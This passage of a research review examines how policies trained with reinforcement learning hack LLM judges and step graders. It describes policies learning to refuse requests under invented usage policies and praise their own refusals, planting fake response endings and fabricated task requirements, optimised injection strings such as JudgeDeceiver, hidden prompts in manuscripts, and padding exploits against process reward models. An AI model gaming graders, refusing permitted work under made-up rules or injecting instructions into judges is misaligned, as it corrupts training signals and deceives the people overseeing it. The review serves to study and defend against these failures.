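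Six further runs were a sharper test of exposure, the product of how often the judge accepts a pattern and how often the policy writes it. Each run planted only two competing patterns. In one pair, the judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%, but the policy wrote "{" roughly four times as often, so "{" had the higher exposure. The policy exploited "{" first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs.

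The formula also explains why policies hacked the more accurate of two judges more often. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against a fine-tuned judge and the original version of that judge. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy hacked the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Ordinary accuracy is measured on real attempts at an answer, so it doesn't show how often a judge will accept a lone "{".

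In the main runs, the model never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Among the runs on hard problems, 13 had at least one pattern above that level, and hacking took hold in 12 of them. But 1.92 is only the lowest exposure at which the researchers saw hacking, and it depends on how long training lasts. Each pattern that became dominant had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before its use rose sharply, and a longer run gives a rarer pattern time to be rewarded as often. In some of the two-pattern runs, the model exploited one pattern and then switched to the other, which had a starting exposure of 0.89 to 1.46.

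### Why only hard problems led to hacking

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became common.

The explanation lies in how the training turns rewards into updates. Like DeepSeek's method, it compares each response only with other responses to the same problem, here in groups of eight. Let q be the share of a group that the judge accepts. If an accepted response earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the group's mean reward is q and its standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each accepted response an advantage of

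A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Training reinforces a response more strongly when A is larger. If an exploit is the only accepted response in its group of eight, q is 1/8 and A is about 2.5. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, A is about 0.35. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted around a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so training reinforced an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

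The judge also rejects an exploit some of the time, and training then makes the exploit less likely. An exploit becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. For example, a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time spreads on hard problems, where the average response succeeds about 21% of the time. On easy problems, where the average is about 64%, the pattern does slightly worse than an honest attempt, so training makes it rarer.

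Adjusting exposure for this made it better at separating exploited patterns from the rest. The score for the 24 runs with the four main judges rose from 0.974 to 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found the same tendency in coding tasks that a model could pass by overwriting the tests. Including easier problems reduced hacking whether or not a monitor was penalising it. This is awkward for developers because a policy also has the most left to learn from hard problems.

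### What hiding the reasoning does to exposure

The judges in Lyu and colleagues' runs saw what the policy had put in its last answer box, the formatting that models use to mark a final result. If there was no box, they saw the last 1,000 characters of the response. For an ordinary attempt, the judges therefore saw a number without the working, which is close to reasoning-blind grading. The exploits had no box, so the judges saw them word for word.

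Hiding the reasoning could not have removed these exploits, because the policy submitted nothing else. Rejecting every response without a boxed answer would have stopped them, though the policy might then have learned to put a "{" in the box.

The study did not compare judges that could and couldn't see the reasoning, but its formula suggests when hiding it should help. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that a policy writes 256 responses per step, and that the judge accepts a certain pattern 60% of the time. If the pattern appears in 5% of the texts that the judge reads, mostly in the reasoning, the exposure is

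256 × 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 7.7

Now hide the reasoning, and suppose that the pattern appears in only 0.3% of answers:

256 × 0.003 × 0.6 ≈ 0.46

Exposure has fallen from four times the 1.92 level to a quarter of it. If the pattern appears in 2% of answers instead, exposure is still about 3.1, and the policy may well learn the hack. Hiding the reasoning helps when the exploit is common in the reasoning but rare in answers, and fails when it is common in both.

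Even in the favourable case, hiding the reasoning may only delay hacking. In the main runs, hacking began to rise sharply at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure. This implies about step 35 with the reasoning visible and after step 600 with it hidden. The second figure is well outside the range that Lyu and colleagues observed, but training runs can be much longer than their 300 steps.

The 60% might also change. Lyu and colleagues measured how often judges accept each string on its own, and a judge might accept the same string more or less often in the middle of a page of working. A developer who hides the reasoning should therefore measure both factors again. Because fine-tuning planted the patterns, the study doesn't show how often they would appear in the reasoning or answers of a larger model without that fine-tuning.

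### Blocking one string at a time

In four other runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated earlier runs but automatically rejected one pattern in both training and testing. The policy hacked the judge in all four. In two of them, the blocked pattern was the one that had prevailed in the original run, and the first successful hack came only 10 and 20 steps later, through a different pattern. The hacking moved within the text submitted for judging, not from the reasoning to the answer.

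Exposure predicted which pattern would come first in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern did not become more common because the judge accepted it on 30% of problems, barely above the 26% rate for the policy's responses overall.

Using a judge that rarely accepted any of the known patterns worked better. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model built to check answers, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy did not hack it in any of its six runs.

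Newer general-purpose models vary widely. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but rejected nearly everything else. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same year, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other strings. Lyu and colleagues didn't train against Qwen3.8-27B because the exposures were too low to expect any hacking. Its low rates are reassuring about these 14 strings but are little evidence about others that a stronger policy might discover.

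### A judge that read the reasoning

A judge that saw the policy's reasoning did no better. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The judge was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the same model the larger policy was trained from. It received the problem, the correct answer, and the policy's reasoning and answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also earned small rule-based rewards for correct formatting.

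Without any safeguard, the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policies had learned to write excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the larger policy ended up solving almost no problems.

| Training reward and safeguard | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Accuracy, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule-based grader, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |
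| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, penalty for drifting from the starting model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation, the paper's own remedy, changes how the policy learns without changing the judge. The premise is that a hack is often a narrow peak in the judge's scores, where an odd arrangement of brackets gets a top score but an almost identical response without them does not. The method therefore penalises steep slopes by maximising J − γ‖∇J‖² instead of the average reward J alone, with γ controlling the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the software calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again.

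The mathematical argument for this assumes that actions vary continuously, but words do not, so the case for it rests mainly on the experiments. A judge could also give high scores across a broad, flat region of wrong answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their method might then make hacking worse. Still, with the judge seeing exactly as much of the reasoning as before, the larger policy came within about five points of the accuracy it reached with a rule-based grader. Whether a policy hacks its grader therefore depends on more than what the grader sees.

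Hiding the reasoning might not have prevented the collapse, because policies can put brackets and tags in an answer as easily as in the reasoning. The rule-based grader ignored what the reasoning said, and policies trained with it did much better, but that grader differed from the judge in every other way too. Comparing this judge with Lyu and colleagues' judges doesn't help either. Policies hacked both kinds, but the training problems and exploits were different, and in one study the researchers had planted the exploits.

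### The missing comparison

No published pair of training runs appears to differ only in whether the grader sees the reasoning. Producing one would take little compute, since training the smaller policy in the GSM8K experiment took about an hour and a half on eight GPUs. The second run would only require leaving the reasoning out of the judge's prompt.

Some related experiments vary something other than whether the grader sees the reasoning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) planted the same flaw in the reward for a model that reasons before replying and for one that doesn't. The reasoning model began exploiting the flaw sooner, though both eventually exploited it almost all the time. This suggests that reasoning can help a model find a hack sooner, but it doesn't show whether a grader should read the reasoning.

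*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) compares models trained to answer questions from retrieved documents, with and without a judge that rewarded sound reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, the version trained with the judge did better in all 12 comparisons. This is some evidence that rewarding reasoning can be useful. But removing the judge removed a source of reward as well as the grader's view of the reasoning, so the gap can't be attributed only to whether a grader saw the reasoning.

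The question-answering study described in the opening section comes closer to a matched test, since one of its rewards checked the full reasoning and another checked only the final answer. But its evaluator scored whichever text it read, whereas in a matched test both graders would score the same answer.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Another way to make a judge harder to fool is to have it write out its reasoning before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using general requests, such as creative writing, that have no reference answer. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges reasoned first, and others gave a score immediately. They then trained policies against each kind of judge and had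 gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

Policies trained against judges that didn't reason showed the familiar pattern of reward hacking, with rising scores from the training judge and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. With reasoning judges, both scores rose, but the researchers read the responses and found that the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add an assessment explaining that the refusal was appropriate. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose even though its prompt already included a rule meant to catch responses written to win high scores.

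The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models, including o4-mini.

These policies wrote no separate reasoning that could be hidden from the judge. The refusal, the invented rule and the flattering assessment were all in the response. The experiment also shows how hard it is to measure hacking with another judge, even a stronger one, because a policy that learns to fool one judge may fool both.

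A judge's reasoning can even introduce a weakness. *Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot* trained three reward models on the same data, one of which wrote a critique before giving its score. The researchers made six superficial changes to a set of responses. Five of the changes lowered all three models' scores. The sixth, adding one confident sentence at the end, raised only the scores from the model that wrote critiques. The rise was a modest 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers added the sentence themselves, so no policy had to discover it. But the result is consistent with the web-agent judges that gave higher scores to confident closing messages.

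Asking the same reward model whether it was being gamed did not help. The question raised its scores for manipulated responses by 0.25 and for genuine ones by 0.21. A separate small model, fine-tuned on about 1,400 examples, was much better at recognising manipulated responses. It scored 0.973 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.420 for the reward model's own score. However, the small model was trained to spot this kind of manipulation, and training a policy against both models would reward it for finding another kind.

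## Instructions to the judge inside the text being judged

The policies that learned to refuse requests and praise their own refusals also used a cruder trick. Liu and colleagues report that the policy ended its refusal with a line saying the response was over, then wrote the praise underneath. The judge was supposed to score everything as one response, but the fake ending made the praise look as if it came from somewhere else. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model obeys text in the material it is processing as if it were an instruction.

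### Why a judge can be commanded

A judge's prompt is usually a template. The developer writes the scoring instructions, and software pastes in the task and the response. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes the judge as a language model working on its instructions and its input joined together. If I stands for the instructions, z for the pasted material and v for a possible verdict, the judge's output depends on

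P(v | I ⊕ z)

where ⊕ means joining one text to the end of another. Headings and special markers show where the response begins and ends, but only training teaches the judge to treat the text on either side differently. A sentence in z that resembles the developer's instructions can therefore work like part of I.

A judge that ignored every command meant to replace the developer's instructions could still be persuaded by a confident claim, which makes the work look better under those instructions. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language raised judges' scores for wrong mathematics solutions by up to 8% on average, and the effect persisted under prompts designed to counter it.

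Instructions to the judge can come from the policy, from a person submitting work, or from a third party whose web page or file the policy passes on. Whether hiding the policy's reasoning helps depends on how the text reaches the judge.

| Who writes the injection | How it reaches the judge | Does hiding the reasoning stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | In its reasoning | Yes |
| The policy | In its answer, a code comment or a file it creates | No |
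| A person submitting work | In the submission | No |
| A third party | Only as a quotation in the policy's reasoning | Yes |
| A third party | In a tool result, a file or the policy's answer | No |

Hiding the reasoning helps less against third-party instructions than the table suggests. Suppose a web agent opens a page containing a hidden note that tells AI judges to mark the task as complete. If the agent copies the note into its reasoning, a judge that can't see the reasoning won't see the copy. But a judge of web agents needs to see what the agent's actions produced, and that includes the original note. Hiding the reasoning could even remove a warning, if the agent had written there that the note looked suspicious.

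### Policies that learn to inject

Lyu and colleagues planted fake system notices and ready-made verdicts in their policies before training, but Liu and colleagues' policies discovered their injections on their own. Injections had appeared in early trials, so Liu's team had added a rule against them to the judge's prompt and marked off the response with special formatting. They later changed the prompt's format, wording and structure, and added rules specifically against the injections to the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority. The injections still fooled gpt-oss-120b, even though its training had covered prompt injection and which instructions should take priority.

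The strategy took a while to appear. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. By the end of training, all 100 responses the researchers inspected from one policy used the strategy.

Another policy, a small Llama model, was trained with a judge that compared two responses at a time. It learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own response met and the rival response might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real. On the hard prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, the policy scored 86.2%, almost the same as OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

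A reasoning-blind reward R(x, y) is supposed to depend on the task x and the visible output y. Here the policy wrote a fake version of the task into its visible output, where a judge that can't see the reasoning would still read it.

### Searching for a string that works

An outside attacker can search for an injection automatically instead of waiting for a policy to find one by chance. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced JudgeDeceiver, an early method for doing this. It targets a judge that picks the best of several responses to a question. The attacker controls one response and knows the question and the judge's prompt, but cannot see the other responses or how many there are.

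The method adds a string δ of about 20 tokens to the attacker's response. It then swaps tokens one at a time to reduce

L(δ) = −α log P(desired verdict) − β log P(label of the attacker's response) + λ · perplexity(δ)

where α, β and λ set the weight of each part. The two logarithms push the judge towards choosing the attacker's response. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so penalising it keeps the string from looking like gibberish that a filter could catch. Since the attacker can't see the real rivals, another model writes stand-ins, and the search continues until the string works wherever the attacker's response appears among them.

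On 20 questions, judges based on OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B chose the attacker's response 88% to 93% of the time when it contained a string prepared for the attack. A handwritten sentence praising the response succeeded only about 10% to 20% of the time. The attack was weaker when the judge compared more responses than the attacker had prepared for. In one test, a string prepared for four responses won 98% of the time when the judge compared four and 79% when it compared five.

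According to the survey, a later version succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on four open models. Strings optimised on Llama-3-8B also fooled Claude 3 Sonnet in 88% of cases and GPT-4 in 79%, so an attacker didn't need access to the target judge's weights.

In case studies, Shi and colleagues also applied the attack to search engines, the selection of software tools, and training on AI feedback, where a judge's preferences become training data for another model. In the last case, the attacker could be someone who posts text online and waits for a developer to collect it, so the injection could affect training even though the policy never wrote it.

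All these judges are now old. The newer Qwen3.8-27B rejected Lyu and colleagues' injection strings, but they had not optimised the strings against that model, as JudgeDeceiver would.

The survey also covers simpler attacks. Raina and colleagues used a small model to find phrases of as few as four words that raised the scores given by larger judges. These phrases worked much better on judges that scored each text separately than on judges that compared two texts. In another study, the usual attacks failed against a commercial judging service from Alibaba, but optimised text followed by long irrelevant padding raised the scores it gave from about 1.5 to over 6.

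Some attackers change the judge before it sees any work. Tong and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of a judge's training data could triple an attacker's score. Ding and colleagues made small edits to the judge's scoring criteria that reduced its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by up to 27.9%, while the judge still did well on the benchmark used to check it. Hiding a policy's reasoning does not affect either attack.

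### Hidden text in exam files

People who submit work to a judge can also hide an injection from human readers. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, tested this with PDF files containing one or two very easy arithmetic questions. Some files began with an instruction for language models to skip the question and give a particular answer. In some of these files the instruction was in black text, and in others it was in white text, which made it invisible on the page.

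Without the added sentence, GPT-4o answered that 1 + 2 = 3 was true. It answered "false" when the sentence told it to, whether the text was black or white. Guo and colleagues tested six models on four such exercises and concluded that even advanced models were vulnerable.

The models in this experiment were answering questions rather than grading answers, so it is only indirect evidence about judges. It does rule out the explanation that injections work because a judge falls back on instructions in the text when the work is too hard for it to assess, since GPT-4o could obviously add 1 and 2.

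### Hidden instructions to reviewers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden similar instructions in scientific manuscripts. Some peer reviewers paste papers into a chatbot and ask it for a review. The reviewer can't see white or tiny text, but the chatbot receives it with the rest of the paper.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, identified 18 such manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the review for the model, with major strengths to emphasise and trivial weaknesses to mention. *Nature* also counted 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Lin searched for known phrases, so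 the search could have missed manuscripts that worded their instructions differently.

It is unclear how often the hidden instructions changed a real review. Lin cites an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, the hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments.

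One defence of the practice was that it exposed reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin objects that such a trap need not benefit the author. It could, for example, ask for a review of a completely different paper, but none of the 18 manuscripts contained an instruction like that.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) drew the same distinction in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. ICML accepted hidden prompts that merely detected AI use, but considered it misconduct to hide a prompt to obtain a favourable review, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. It compared this misconduct to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept one. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) also quotes an author who said a major conference had rejected their paper without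 review because of a hidden prompt.

Conference organisers then started using injections themselves. For ICML 2026, a team led by Nihar Shah put hidden prompts in every submitted paper to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. The organisers report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) that they rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers with a stake in those papers broke the rules.

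NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also used hidden prompts in 2026, and some reviewers objected. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the reviewers' copy of her own. She called it a "poor mechanism", while Shah defended such prompts as "viable and feasible", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. The organisers also had to tell reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers' authors.

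ICML's results are useful evidence about current judges because they involve whatever chatbots reviewers were using in early 2026. Many of those chatbots still followed instructions hidden in a document. The results don't show how many would have followed an instruction to praise the paper, which a chatbot might treat as more suspicious than a harmless request.

### Telling the judge what is at stake

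Developers can also accidentally influence a judge through their own instructions. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every response under four system prompts, giving 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. The others each added that the evaluated model would be retrained for low scores, permanently shut down for low scores, or deployed to millions of users for high scores.

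The judges became slightly more lenient under all three warnings. In the most-quoted result, the share of 150 subtly harmful responses that DeepSeek-R1-32B labelled unsafe fell 9.8 percentage points, from 33.1% to 23.3%. The paper's abstract attributes this drop to the threats of retraining and shutdown, but its results show that it happened under the promise of deployment. On the same responses, the threat of retraining lowered the share by 7.1 points and the threat of shutdown by 2.3.

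The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each combination of judge and warning on the two safety benchmarks, but averaging their detailed results gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Judges became more lenient in 46 of the 72 comparisons, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10. Some of this leniency was an improvement, since the judges also wrongly flagged fewer safe responses.

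A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1-32B's own reasoning found no mention of the warnings in any of 4,560 judgments. A developer reading the judge's reasoning would therefore have had little chance of noticing their effect. (A keyword search could miss an indirect reference.)

Hiding the policy's reasoning would make no difference here, because the warning was in the judge's system prompt. The developer can leave the warning out. A policy could write the same warning in its reasoning or answer, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test that. The warning would probably have less effect there. In a study by Maloyan and Namiot that the survey covers, attacks through the system prompt succeeded 15 percentage points more often than attacks inside the submitted work.

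### Defences that cover more routes

Hiding a model's reasoning from the judge blocks instructions written there as completely as it blocks persuasion, but it doesn't block instructions placed elsewhere. The main alternatives cover more than the reasoning but are less reliable.

A developer can separate data from instructions by putting the work being judged in a marked block and telling or training the judge never to obey anything inside it. In principle, this covers every row of the earlier table, but gpt-oss-120b had both the markings and the training and still failed. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time.

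Stripping untrusted text works best when the injection is invisible. Guo and colleagues gave their models screenshots of two of the exam files, and none of the models could read the white text. A judge that receives images of pages, or only the text a person could read, would therefore not see most of the instructions hidden in the manuscripts. This doesn't stop visible injections, like the fake ending in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

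Filters for suspicious wording work inconsistently. Perplexity filters caught many of Raina and colleagues' short phrases, but the three detection methods tested against JudgeDeceiver missed 40% to 100% of its strings. Breaking the text into different tokens can disrupt an optimised string, but it also makes the judge worse at assessing honest work.

Stripping is far more effective when the answer has a strict format. If the answer to a mathematics problem must be a whole number, software can reject anything else before the judge sees it, so the answer can't contain a command. Software can't filter an essay this way because an essay has no strict format.

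A judge can also check claims against evidence. An injection might convince a judge that an airline has issued a refund, but it can't create the refund in the airline's database. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what three judges saw on seven benchmarks and found that what a judge saw mattered more than which judge they used. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to respect, the answers ended up worse than the originals on question answering and instruction following.

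That is a reason not to strip too much. But evidence from web pages and files can contain injections too, so showing the judge more of it gives third parties more opportunities to influence the judge. Kumar and colleagues found that about a tenth of the source material provided nearly all the benefit, which suggests a possible compromise. Showing the judge only the relevant extract would leave less room for an injection, provided that the policy doesn't choose the extract.

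A committee of seven different models was the strongest defence that Maloyan and Namiot tested, and it reduced the success rate of attacks to between 10% and 19%. Someone with one bad paper to submit might still try an attack at those odds. In training, that rate could be low enough to stop an injection from spreading on problems where honest attempts succeed more often, but not on problems that the policy almost never solves.

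## Graders that reward reasoning steps and explanations

Hiding a model's reasoning from a grader keeps that reasoning from misleading the grader, but also withholds information the grader could use. A grader that sees only the final answer can't tell a sound solution from a lucky one. In 2022 and 2023, several prominent safety papers treated this as a serious risk and argued for rewarding the reasoning as well as the result. Their argument still has some merit, but policies have since learned to hack graders that score individual steps, often very quickly.

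### A right answer from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K. In one of the problems, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained only on final answers solved it like this:

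1. Three outings with two changes each make 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. "There are 2 days in a day", so that makes 6 × 2 = 12.
3. The final answer is 12.

The answer is correct, so outcome supervision gives the solution the full reward of 1. For process supervision, the researchers asked people to find the first step with a major mistake, and counted that step and every later one as incorrect. The three steps here would score 1, 0 and 0, so the solution would get a reward of one third if the scores are averaged, or 0 if the lowest score is used.

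The main experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the correct answer, then repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they fine-tuned it to imitate complete solutions written by people. In testing, each model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The reward model learned from labels for either final answers (an outcome reward model) or steps (a process reward model).

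| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model trained only on final answers more often reached a right answer through a wrong step. The last column is noisy because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to object to a step, or as high as 31.7% if one objection was enough. The 11.4% could likewise be from 4.8% to 18.0%.

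The outcome reward model improved the reasoning steps even though its training included no step labels. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that mathematics is a favourable case, because wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers. In other domains bad behaviour can increase reward, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting higher satisfaction.

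The safety argument for having people evaluate each action separately is that training then doesn't encourage an assistant to manipulate its user. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction gains by nudging the user towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. With separate evaluation, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it.

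### Choosing among solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They then fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 to predict the labels. This process reward model scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct.

For each of 500 problems from MATH, another model wrote 1,860 solutions, and the process-supervised reward model picked one. Its choices were correct 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model's choices were correct 72.4% of the time, according to a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. The two reward models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical and only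 the labels differed.

Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. It also didn't seem to reduce performance, which they described as a negative alignment tax. Anthropic similarly suggested in *Core Views on AI Safety* that limiting training to this kind of learning might be the simplest way to address many safety problems.

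Lightman and colleagues never used their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model could not learn to make mistakes the reward model would miss. The survey found that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is much less clear.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

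Newer evidence suggests that outcome rewards can leave a model's reasoning with little connection to its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on 40 tasks, many of them logic or algorithm puzzles, rewarding only the answer. They measured the reasoning in two ways.

The first measure, causal importance, is about whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens and made the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability that it then gives its original answer, and p_T is the probability with the full reasoning, then

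causal importance = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut-off point. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it started reasoning.

The second measure, sufficiency, measures whether someone else could answer the problem from the reasoning alone. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning, then asked GPT-4o-mini to solve the problem twice, first from the reasoning alone and then with the question included. Sufficiency is the share of cases in which it gave the same answer both times.

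In the 3-billion-parameter model, training reduced causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Some of the tasks didn't need reasoning at all. On tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 percentage points better. On the other tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by about 18 points. Larger models working on harder problems may depend more on their written reasoning.

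Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on worked examples from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning, which they tried on eight of the worst tasks. With 64 examples, sufficiency ended at around 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 with none, and accuracy also rose. This remedy doesn't require a grader that reads the reasoning.

The other remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward. Adding either one generally improved both without hurting accuracy. Rewarding sufficiency requires another model to read the reasoning, but causal importance is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so the policy has no judge to persuade. A policy could still inflate causal importance in principle by writing pages of filler and leaving the deciding step until the end. In practice, the rewarded reasoning contained more task-specific intermediate steps.

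### How step scores reward padding

A process reward model scores every step, and training has to combine those scores. Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow each action. If most steps earn a positive score, a longer solution earns more than a shorter one, even if the extra steps achieve nothing.

The invented scores below show which solutions would be rewarded under different ways of combining step scores. The first solution has three good steps that score 0.9 each and a wrong one that scores 0.2. The second has the same steps plus 16 true but useless ones, such as restatements of the question, that also score 0.9 each. The third is a single harmless remark that scores 0.9.

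| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one wrong | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The same with 16 filler steps | 17.3 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| One harmless remark | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Adding up the scores for each reasoning step strongly rewards padding. Averaging them still rewards it, because filler steps dilute the effect of a wrong one. Taking the minimum or the product removes that reward, but the model may then score highest by writing almost nothing.

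Policies have learned to exploit step scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on OpenAI's step labels and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they used the sum of the step scores as the reward, training collapsed at step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The reward model had given positive scores to steps that planned the solution and negative scores to wrong steps in carrying out the plan, so the policy could raise its total by planning and never solving the problem.

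The researchers' solution was to let the worst step decide. They multiplied each step score r_i by a weight:

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

T is a small positive number that controls how sharply the weights are concentrated on low scores. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its whole score and every other step gets zero. With this change, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3%.

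At around step 270, however, the policy began to write replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The reward model scored each step using only the text up to that point, so the scores couldn't reflect whether a solution followed. Every run that relied only on step scores eventually led to some form of reward hacking.

Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on final answers. Most of that lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined method scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three methods averaged between 45% and 46%. The clearer benefit was speed. On one benchmark, models trained with step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

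The combined reward wasn't completely safe either. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, that model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker rewarded these solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Other ways to exploit a step grader

Several other projects have run into similar problems:

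- *ScalePRM* (2025) gave the average step score a weight of 40% and the verdict on the whole solution a weight of 60%. Its policy kept adding steps throughout training, as the table above would predict.
- In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), policies trained with two existing kinds of step grader learned to repeat themselves. Their rewards rose quickly while their accuracy fell.
- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a judge for writing critiques similar to those written by people. The judge first learned to write far too many critiques. After a change to the reward, it learned to write the same critique over and over.
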